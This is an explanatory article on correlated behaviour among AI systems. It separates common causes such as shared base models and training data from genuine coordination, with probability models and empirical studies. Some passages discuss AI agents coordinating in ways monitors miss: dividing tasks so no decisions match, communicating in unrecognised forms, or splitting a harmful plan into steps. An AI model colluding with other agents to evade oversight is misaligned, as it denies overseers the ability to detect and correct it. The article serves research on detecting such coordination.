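# Correlated behavior from shared training and genuine coordination among AI systems

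## Ways AI systems come to act alike

AI systems with different owners often do the same kind of work, such as screening job applicants, setting prices and trading on financial markets. Sometimes many of them make the same choice at once, including the same mistake. They may each reach the same answer separately because they have a common origin, such as the same underlying model or training data. Or they may coordinate, each adjusting its behavior to the others. These causes need different remedies. Blocking messages between systems does not fix a flaw they all share, and replacing the model may do little if the systems have reasons to act together.

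Suppose a woman applies for similar jobs at two companies. Each company uses an AI system to screen résumés, and both systems reject her. She can't tell from the rejections alone why both systems turned her down. She may plainly lack a qualification. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who tries to become a lawyer without passing the bar exam. Both systems may have read the same faulty record, such as a background check that lists another person's conviction under her name. The companies may have bought products that run on the same base model, and that model may rate her too low because of something in her history, such as a long gap between jobs. Each system may have predicted that the other company would reject her, and counted this against her. Or the two systems may have exchanged messages about her.

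People produced this kind of agreement long before software did. Bommasani and colleagues note that hiring managers at different companies often picked the same candidates because their companies had the same needs or because they held the same prejudices. But needs, prejudices and tastes also varied between companies, so an applicant rejected by one still had a chance at another. Software can remove much of that variation. If every company used the same deterministic system with the same criteria, each applicant would get an interview at every company or at none.

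### How different products come to share a model

A base model, which many researchers call a "foundation model," is a general model that a developer trains on a very large body of data and that other people then turn into products. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A company that wants a résumé screener can fine-tune the base model, which means adjusting its weights through a further, much shorter round of training on examples of the task, such as several thousand résumés with recruiters' decisions. The company can also leave the weights unchanged and write instructions, called a prompt, for the model to follow.

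Each running copy of the resulting product is an instance, with its own instructions and history. Two instances of one model have identical weights but may behave differently because they have read different things. A system that takes actions by itself over many steps is usually called an "agent". Agents can resemble one another in ways that people cannot. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that developers can copy, branch and fine-tune agents, so two agents may have the same weights, the same history, both or neither.

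Many AI products are built on a few base models, mainly because of cost. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that only well-resourced organizations can afford to create the most advanced models. Copying a finished model is easy, and it spreads the expense of training over millions of instances. They expected a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, though they noted that new developers had recently matched the best models at lower cost. More developers would not necessarily bring much more variety, because different developers' training data overlap heavily and some developers train their models on text that other models wrote.

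Concentration among vendors also contributes to similar behavior. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 figure from HireVue, a hiring software vendor, of 700 client companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. A shared vendor does not guarantee identical decisions, because the vendor may customize its product for each client, and a client may weigh the product's recommendation against other information.

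### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives this situation its name, algorithmic monoculture, and defines it as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name is an analogy to farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. Computer security researchers had already used the analogy, and legal scholars had applied it to credit scoring, where lenders' methods had grown similar and failed together when economic conditions changed.

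Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even in normal times, whereas the farming analogy suggests that it improves decisions until a shock makes them much worse. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every client. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the vendor, the second firm chooses from the same list as the first, without an independent ranking that might correct its errors. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the vendor's ranking whatever the other firm does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their own rankings.

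*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on how large such losses can be in one kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for several other models.

Bommasani and colleagues widened the concept of monoculture to include different systems made from the same parts, such as one training dataset or one base model. Companies often share parts in this way, but they seldom run exactly the same system. The researchers also shifted the focus from firms to applicants. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common parts will produce more outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get the same result from every system more often than the systems' separate error rates predict. The hypothesis needs testing, because fine-tuning on different data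 might undo much of the effect of a common base model.

### Correlation and common causes

Monoculture is one example of a common cause, a single factor that makes several systems act alike although none of them responds to another. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the idea a precise form in a book published in 1956. Let A and B be two events, here the two rejections. They are positively correlated if they happen together more often than independent events would:

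p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

According to Reichenbach's principle, such a correlation exists because A causes B, because B causes A, or because some earlier factor C causes both. In this last case C "screens off" A from B. Once we know whether C occurred, learning about A tells us nothing more about B:

p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to the principle, notably from quantum physics, but it is an adequate guide for software.

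Reichenbach's own illustration is a theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to this example. The food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Neither actor infects the other, and the excess comes entirely from the food.

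A single coincidence does not prove a common cause. In the example, on a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, so roughly one time in eight they fell ill separately. Likewise, one applicant's two rejections cannot show that the screening systems have a common flaw. A pattern over thousands of applicants might, but the systems may have more than one common cause of error. If two systems have the same base model and also use records from the same data broker, their errors will still be correlated after adjusting for the base model, so correlation that remains after such an adjustment is not yet evidence of coordination.

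### A test for coordination

Agents coordinate when they choose their actions based on what they know or expect of each other's actions. This suggests testing whether an agent would have acted differently if it had expected the others to act differently. "Expect" here means only that some information or prediction about the others affects what the agent does, whether or not the agent is conscious. An earlier version of the idea appears in sociology, where Max Weber counted an action as social to the extent that the person acting takes account of how others behave.

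In the hiring case, a system that rejects the applicant because she lacks a license, or because it relies on a faulty record or a flawed base model, would reject her whatever it expected the other company to do. A system that rejects her because it predicts that the other company will reject her would have decided differently if it had predicted otherwise, so it passes the test. In the case that worries Kleinberg and Raghavan, each firm in their model prefers the vendor's ranking whatever its competitor chooses, so the firms arrive at a monoculture without coordinating, even though each knows it has a competitor.

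| | Does the agent's choice depend on what it expects of the others? | What happens if messages stop? | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | No | The pattern continues | Both systems have the same base model or read the same faulty record |
| Tacit coordination | Yes | The pattern continues, since there were no messages | Each system predicts the other's rejection |
| Coordination by communication | Yes | The pattern weakens, unless the agents can predict each other | The systems exchange messages about the applicant |

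AI systems can behave alike without coordinating. In 1696 Leibniz, writing about the soul and the body, imagined two clocks in perfect agreement. They might influence each other, a workman might keep adjusting both, or a clockmaker might have built them well enough to always keep the same time. If good construction explains the agreement, stopping one clock would leave the other's behavior unchanged. The workman is also a common cause, but one that keeps acting, much like a developer who sends the same update to every copy of a model. In a human example from the philosopher John Searle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered about a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They may dodge one another on the way, but they do not run there together. Searle contrasted them with dancers who perform the same movements as part of an outdoor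 ballet.

AI systems can also coordinate by behaving differently, as members of a team do when they split a job. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a hiring example in which behaving differently improves results. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and each of two firms has jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's AI agent studies either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both agents study the same source, they make the same errors and 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 73% if they study different sources. Two agents that deliberately divided the sources between them would disagree about more applicants, so a monitor that looked only for matching decisions would miss their coordination.

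### Predicting a similar agent

Common origin can also help agents coordinate, because an agent may use its resemblance to another agent to predict what the other will do. This case is the hardest to classify by observation. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) describes a simple version. Two players who cannot communicate each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random picks would match 1% of the time, but people often succeed by choosing a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

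Suppose two instances of one model play a game that rewards them for picking the same number, and both pick 50. The model may pick 50 whenever anyone asks it for a number, in which case its training explains the match. Or each instance may have worked out that the other would find 50 the obvious choice, in which case they coordinated tacitly. The answers are the same either way. The two cases would look different only if one instance had reason to expect another number from its partner. It would still pick 50 if it was acting from habit, but would switch if it was trying to match.

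Some philosophers think that similarity gives agents a reason to cooperate even where each would gain by cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe how a player might reason against a near-copy of itself. Its opponent will probably choose as it does, so if it cooperates the opponent will too, and it should therefore cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality, and it fits what philosophers call evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each player still does better by defecting. Whoever is right, an agent that cooperates with its copy for this reason and would defect against a stranger is coordinating. Its decision depends on how strongly it believes the other's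 choice is correlated with its own, so a researcher who applies the test here has to vary that belief.

Agents that can predict one another can still do badly. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) covers the El Farol problem, in which N agents want to use something that has room for only C of them. If each goes independently with probability C/N, overcrowding occurs at a predictable rate. If all of them apply the same fixed reasoning to the same attendance record, they tend to go together and stay away together. For example, when each agent stays home because it expects the others to go, no one goes.

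### Applying the test from outside

The test concerns what agents would have done under a different expectation, but an observer normally sees only what they did. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) point out in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* that matching outputs can come from common training data, prompts, environments or reward pressures. They propose measuring how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's, a quantity called mutual information. This may expose links that are not visible in behavior. But mutual information is itself a kind of correlation, and Berg and colleagues stress that a high value can reflect a common input as well as direct interaction. A model's written reasoning is another source of clues, which Perrault and Wilder consider rich but sometimes unreliable.

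Researchers learn more by intervening than by watching. Perrault and Wilder suggest varying an agent's payoffs, its means of cooperating, or its beliefs about the other agent. An agent that helps its copy because it cares about the group itself should keep helping when their rewards conflict, while one that helps only because copies usually share its goals should stop. Changing the agent's beliefs comes closest to the counterfactual test, but the match is imperfect because the agent may ignore what the researcher says about its partner or draw unintended conclusions from it.

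A related method changes only the incentive. Ballestero and colleagues asked models the same questions under three conditions: no reward for matching a partner's answer, a reward for matching it, and a reward for differing from it. This lets them separate baseline similarity ("primary" monoculture) from adjustment to incentives ("strategic" monoculture). An agent that ignored its partner would have no reason to answer differently across the three conditions.

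Other kinds of evidence address only part of the test. A mathematical model can show what pattern each mechanism would produce, but it assumes the mechanism. When researchers question AI models in isolation, without hinting that other agents exist, the models have no opportunity to coordinate, so agreement beyond chance must come from common causes. These experiments don't show whether the same models would coordinate if they had the opportunity.

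Experimenters can open or close a channel between agents in an interacting group, but what counts as a channel is not always clear. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents share a data store that each agent's instructions describe as its own scratch space. Two of the agents hold complementary halves of a calculation. If one finds the other's half in the store, it can use that work without expecting anything of another agent. Information passes between the two, as in communication, but on a strict reading of the test they do not coordinate.

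Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely alter what a deployed system expects, so they depend on changes that happen for other reasons, such as a company's switch to a new vendor. Incident reports may contain the agents' messages, which can establish communication directly. If the logs contain no messages, a common cause and tacit coordination both remain possible. Hammond and colleagues add that AI agents may communicate in forms very different from ours, so an investigator may not recognize a message in the log.

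## Mathematical models of shared failure and coordinated action

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of shared failure decades before companies deployed AI agents. They wanted programs for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants that almost never fail. One proposal was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and a lasting mismatch between their outputs disconnected the system.

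### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult the same reference books. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

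Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million inputs, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two inputs. A shared classroom does not explain this, because two programs from different universities failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

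The programs did not interact, so their joint failures came from common causes. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one had tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others and lead different people into the same error. They did not blame the specification for the shared errors.

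Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But later experiments gave similar results, according to *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001). The review also reports that redundancy still helped, since majority votes among three of the original 27 programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs.

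Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many of the programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by computing the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This shared fault appeared in programs from different vendors and in different programming languages. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but could not remove a fault that two of the three shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence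 in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of programming tasks and found that voting delivered less than half the improvement that independence would allow.

### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even if their programmers work in complete isolation. Imagine everyone who might write the program. For a given input, let t be the proportion of these people whose programs would fail on it. Now pick two of them at random. On that one input, the first program's failure tells us nothing about the second program, so both fail with probability t × t. Inputs differ in difficulty, however, so we need the average of t² over all inputs, written E[t²]. The variance of t is by definition E[t²] − (E[t])², which gives:

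P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The term (E[t])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and Var(t) is the excess. Var(t) is positive unless t is the same for practically every input. Two isolated programmers will therefore produce programs that fail together more often than independent programs would whenever some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In Reichenbach's terms, the input is a common cause that screens off one failure from the other.

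Shared training adds a further term. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that each programmer comes separately from the same population, but two AI products may have the same base model. Let t_B be the probability that a product made from base model B fails on a given input, and let t now be the average of t_B over all base models. The same algebra gives, for two products with one base model:

P(both fail) = (E[t])² + Var(t) + E[Var(t_B)]

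The variance in the last term is across base models on a single input, averaged over inputs. Suppose that, on some input, half of all base models always cause their products to fail and the other half never do. Two products then both fail with probability 1/4 if their base models are chosen separately, and with probability 1/2 if they share a base model.

To measure the effect of a common base model, researchers should compare products that share one with products that do not. If they instead compared how often products fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent, they would count failures caused by difficult inputs as an effect of shared training. Even the first comparison may understate the effect of shared training, because some errors common to all base models may come from overlap in their training data.

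Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. An input now has one failure probability, t_A, for programs made by method A and another, t_B, for programs made by method B:

P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of all inputs are numbers and half are text. Programs made by method A fail on 2% of the numbers and none of the text, while programs made by method B fail on 2% of the text and none of the numbers. Each program fails on 1% of all inputs, but a program made by A and a program made by B never fail on the same input.

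Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. The possibility of negative covariance still matters for detecting coordination, because two AI systems whose failures never overlap may look as if they have divided up the work when they only had different training.

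### Ten systems that each fail 1% of the time

A small share of inputs that are hard for every system can make simultaneous failure much more likely. Take ten systems that each fail on 1% of inputs. If they fail independently, all ten fail on the same input with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Suppose instead that 0.5% of inputs are hard, and that each system independently fails on hard inputs 90% of the time and on the rest about 0.55% of the time. Each system still fails on 1% of inputs, but all ten fail together with probability 0.005 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17%. If a service sent a million inputs a day to all ten systems, all ten would fail on about 1,700 of them.

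A majority vote gives limited protection here. If the systems failed independently, a vote among three of them would be wrong on about 0.03% of inputs. With the hard inputs, it is wrong on about 0.5%, and adding more systems does not help because most systems fail on each hard input.

The correlation between any two of these systems is 0.4, but this does not determine how often all ten fail together. In each row of the following table, every system fails on 1% of inputs.

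| How the systems fail | Two given systems both fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| With probability 0.5 on 1.6% of inputs, rarely on the rest | 0.41% | 0.0016% |
| With probability 0.9 on 0.5% of inputs, rarely on the rest | 0.41% | 0.17% |
| Always on 0.4% of inputs, rarely on the rest | 0.41% | 0.40% |
| As identical copies | 1% | 1% |

The three middle rows have the same correlation between pairs, yet the probability of total failure varies by a factor of about 250. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe coincident errors. How often pairs of AI models err together is therefore a poor guide to how often many of them would err together.

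These figures all assume that the ten systems receive the same input. Ten identical copies that each handle an unrelated input fail independently, and the probability that all fail at once returns to 10⁻²⁰. Joint failure requires both a shared flaw and something that triggers it in every copy at about the same time, such as a market crash or a widely copied malicious prompt.

### How many agents act at once

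Some harms depend on how many agents do the same thing, for example when too many draw power from one grid. Suppose each of N agents acts with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is r. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances, each p(1−p), and N(N−1) covariances, each r × p(1−p). The appendix to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* writes the result as:

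Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

With 100 agents and p = 0.5, an average of 50 agents act. The standard deviation is 5 if they decide independently, but about 16.5 if r is 0.1. Suppose the grid can serve 60 agents. Independent agents exceed that capacity a little under 2% of the time, while correlated agents exceed it about a quarter of the time if their total follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* offers this effect as an explanation for the overloads in its experiments with language models.

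Adding more agents does not average out correlated behavior. With 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is 50, or 0.5% of the group. With r = 0.1, it is about 1,580, or nearly 16% of the group, almost the same share as with 100 agents. At this correlation, the total for a group of any size varies, relative to the group's size, at least as much as the total for ten independent agents.

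The formula does not identify the cause of a correlation. A correlation of 0.1 could come from a common base model, a common news feed or agents that copy one another. If agents respond identically to a common condition and otherwise decide independently, r cannot be negative, for the same reason that Eckhardt and Lee's extra term cannot be. A negative r therefore means that the agents respond differently to the condition, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, or that their decisions depend on one another in some other way.

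Well-organized agents may produce a negative correlation too small to notice. Suppose 100 agents share a resource with room for 50, and they agree on a new random schedule each day so that exactly 50 use it. The total has zero variance, so the formula gives r = −1/99. The coordination is visible in the constant total, but someone who watched only two of the agents would see almost no connection between them.

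### Harms that need different actions

Similar behavior is enough to overload a grid, but other harms require agents to do different things. Suppose a harm requires ten different steps, each done by a different agent. Ten identical deterministic agents with identical inputs all choose the same step and leave the other nine undone. If each agent instead chooses independently, with equal probability for each step, only 10! of the 10¹⁰ possible combinations cover all ten steps, a probability of about 0.04%. Agents that can communicate can divide the steps among themselves.

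| Agents | Different steps done, on average | Probability that all ten are done |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical agents with identical inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Ten agents choosing at random | 6.5 | 0.04% |
| Thirty agents choosing at random | 9.6 | 63% |
| A hundred agents choosing at random | Almost 10 | 99.97% |
| Ten agents that assign the steps | 10 | 100% |

The rows for larger groups show that having more agents can make up for a lack of coordination, but only if repeating a step does not harm the plan and the order of the steps does not matter. If ten agents act one after another and the steps must come in a fixed order, random choices succeed on average once in ten billion attempts. Every row also assumes that each agent takes one of the ten steps, but most agents in a real system would presumably be doing something harmless. If one agent can do all ten steps itself, it can cause the harm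 without correlation or coordination.

The result for identical agents depends heavily on their inputs also being identical. Real instances have different instructions and histories, and even a serial number would be enough to divide the work. If ten instances are numbered from 1 to 10 and each does the step that matches its number, they complete the plan without exchanging a message. As with the two instances that both pick 50, this is tacit coordination only if each follows the rule because it expects the others to do so. Agents that act in turn and can see which steps remain could also finish the job without messages, much like the agents that used each other's work in a shared data store.

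### When "coordinated" means "identical"

In some models, "coordinated" describes agents that merely do the same thing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how natural selection might act on lineages of AI systems, where all instances in a lineage share a policy. An instance can either help humans, which reduces its own growth, or use all its resources to make more instances. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every instance in a lineage. Humans then restore some instances, favoring those that helped them, so helping acts as insurance.

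In the main version of the model, the instances share the shock but choose their actions independently. Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, and only helpers recover from a shock. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest when a fifth of its instances help. The rest grow faster in normal times, and the helpers ensure that some of the lineage survives a shock.

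An appendix covers what Lo and Zhao call "coordinated action", in which all the instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation. The lineage can no longer hedge, so selection favors either always helping or never helping, unless the two are exactly tied. With the numbers above, it favors always helping, because a lineage that was not helping when a shock hit would die out.

The equations for this case require only that the instances act alike, although Lo and Zhao introduce it by saying that instances may coordinate when they are parts of a larger system. Copying one random draw to every instance would have the same effect, even if no instance took account of the others. Instances that really coordinated for the good of their lineage would assign a fifth of the group to help humans and leave the rest to multiply, rather than all act alike. The model attributes this same mixture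 to instances acting independently.

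## Tests of isolated models for shared errors

When researchers question models one at a time, the models cannot coordinate, so any agreement beyond chance must have a common cause. That cause may be shared training, but it may also be the questions, because isolated systems fail together whenever some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model showed. Researchers still disagree about how to separate these two effects.

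### Measuring outcome homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues needed a number with which to test their component-sharing hypothesis. They took the rate at which all systems fail the same person and divided it by the rate that independent failures would produce:

H = P(all systems fail the same person) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose three companies' screening systems each wrongly reject 20% of 1,000 qualified applicants. If the systems err independently, all three will reject about 8 of the same people, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.8%. If all three actually reject the same 40 people, H is 40/8, or 5. A value of 1 means no homogenization, and three identical systems would score 25. Two identical systems with the same error rate would score only 5, so comparing H between groups of different sizes makes little sense.

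H also rises when some applicants are harder to judge than others, regardless of what the systems have in common. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared sets of systems that judged the same people. They used small classifiers, such as logistic regressions and simple neural networks. The classifiers made two predictions about German loan contracts and three about people in a US census survey, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The researchers trained all the classifiers on the same sample of people in one version, and each on its own sample of the same population in the other.

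The two versions were about equally accurate, but the classifiers trained on one sample generally, but not always, failed the same people more often. Both versions faced the same hard cases, so the shared data probably explains the difference. The gap closed as the samples grew, since large samples from one population resemble each other. Homogenization was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that checks only group averages could miss it.

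Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some systems started from random weights, and others used CLIP, a general image model. Under the hypothesis, the systems without a base model should have been the least homogeneous, but they were the most homogeneous. The researchers guess that these systems had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training data kept the others from doing so.

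Among systems that used a base model, for both images and text, those that kept its weights fixed and trained only a final classifier were more homogeneous than those that fine-tuned all the weights. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights of RoBERTa, a language model, produced about as much homogenization as full fine-tuning. The share of weights that two products have in common is therefore a poor predictor of how alike they will be.

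These results date from 2022, and the base models were tiny by current standards. The experiments also did not compare systems that share a base model with systems built on different ones, the comparison that matters most to a company choosing a vendor.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied the same problem from an insurance perspective. They trained models to predict Californian house prices and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlations were strongest between similar algorithms, such as two neural networks. Some houses being hard to price could explain why every pair was correlated, but it would not obviously explain why similar algorithms were correlated more strongly.

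### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models. Using mostly multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This measure excludes agreement on right answers, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

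Their data came from two public leaderboards: the company Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's HELM, with 71. The researchers also estimated how agreement between two models varied with the features of the pair.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
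| Increase if they have the same architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Models that shared a developer or architecture agreed more often, as the component-sharing hypothesis predicts. On HELM, however, accuracy was much more strongly associated with agreement than a shared developer was. Some pairs made almost identical errors for no obvious reason. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

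The researchers also had 20 models rate résumés for job openings and used the ratings to simulate a hiring market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random, ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a bad match for the job, so not all of this agreement is error.

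Random guessing is also a weak baseline for the multiple-choice results, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting and some options end up more tempting than others. Suppose that one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the models that miss a question, and the other two attract 15% each. When two models both miss the question and their errors are independent, they will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time. That is well above the 33% expected from random guessing and not far below the 60% on HELM.

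Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy as the real ones would agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 81% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it also reflects their confidence.

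Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher κ, consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty did not explain why similarity rises with accuracy. This check does not measure how much similarity would remain if all questions were equally hard.

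Shared errors matter when developers use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

The same pattern may extend to forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet correlated at 0.82, and each model's errors correlated at about 0.75 with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen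 in training made little difference. Spiro concluded that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a common bias than they look, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome. Two forecasters who named probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and knew nothing about the events or each other would still have correlated errors. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any that Spiro found. Spiro's figure for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research, not from people answering these questions. A better sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance that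 events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities and measured errors in powers of ten. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which alone makes their errors correlate. After removing this tendency, the researchers still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on each question. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The remaining correlation could come from similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key, although suspected mistakes in the key explained little.

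Fortuna and Bertalanič also measured how much is gained by asking one model many times. On any given question, the instances' answers scattered independently around the model's usual answer, as they should if the instances are isolated. But that usual answer was often wrong, so across questions the errors of two instances had a correlation of about 0.91. By a standard formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)r), thirty instances are worth only 1.1 independent estimates. In the median case, averaging the answers of thirty instances gave an error just 1.7% smaller than that of a single instance.

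### Adjusting for question difficulty

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove the effect of difficulty with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method, called item response theory, gives each model m a skill θ and each question i a difficulty b and a slope a:

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a slope of 1, a model of skill 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. If two such models take a test with equal numbers of these questions, both will be wrong on 42% of them, whereas multiplying their overall error rates gives 33%. The adjustment scores each answer as 1 or 0, subtracts the predicted probability, and checks whether the remainders, called residuals, are still correlated, which they would not be in this example.

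Zinner applied the method to the records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median value of Goel and colleagues' measure was 0.498 before adjustment, and the median correlation between residuals was −0.018 after adjustment. The two numbers are on different scales, but the result suggests that most of the shared failures could come from hard questions. The groups of models that did fail together hardly matched the models' developers. In a test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models of different families.

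Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) had made a similar adjustment a few months earlier in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. The correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. This result comes from researchers who had worked on the idea themselves, since Nikhil Garg worked on both studies and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the paper that defined algorithmic monoculture.

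The adjustment can also remove real effects of shared training, because it estimates difficulty from the answers of the models under test. Suppose every model in a test is a copy of the same one. The copies all get a question right or all get it wrong, so the method classifies each question as very easy or very hard. Difficulty then accounts for all of their agreement, and the copies appear to be independent.

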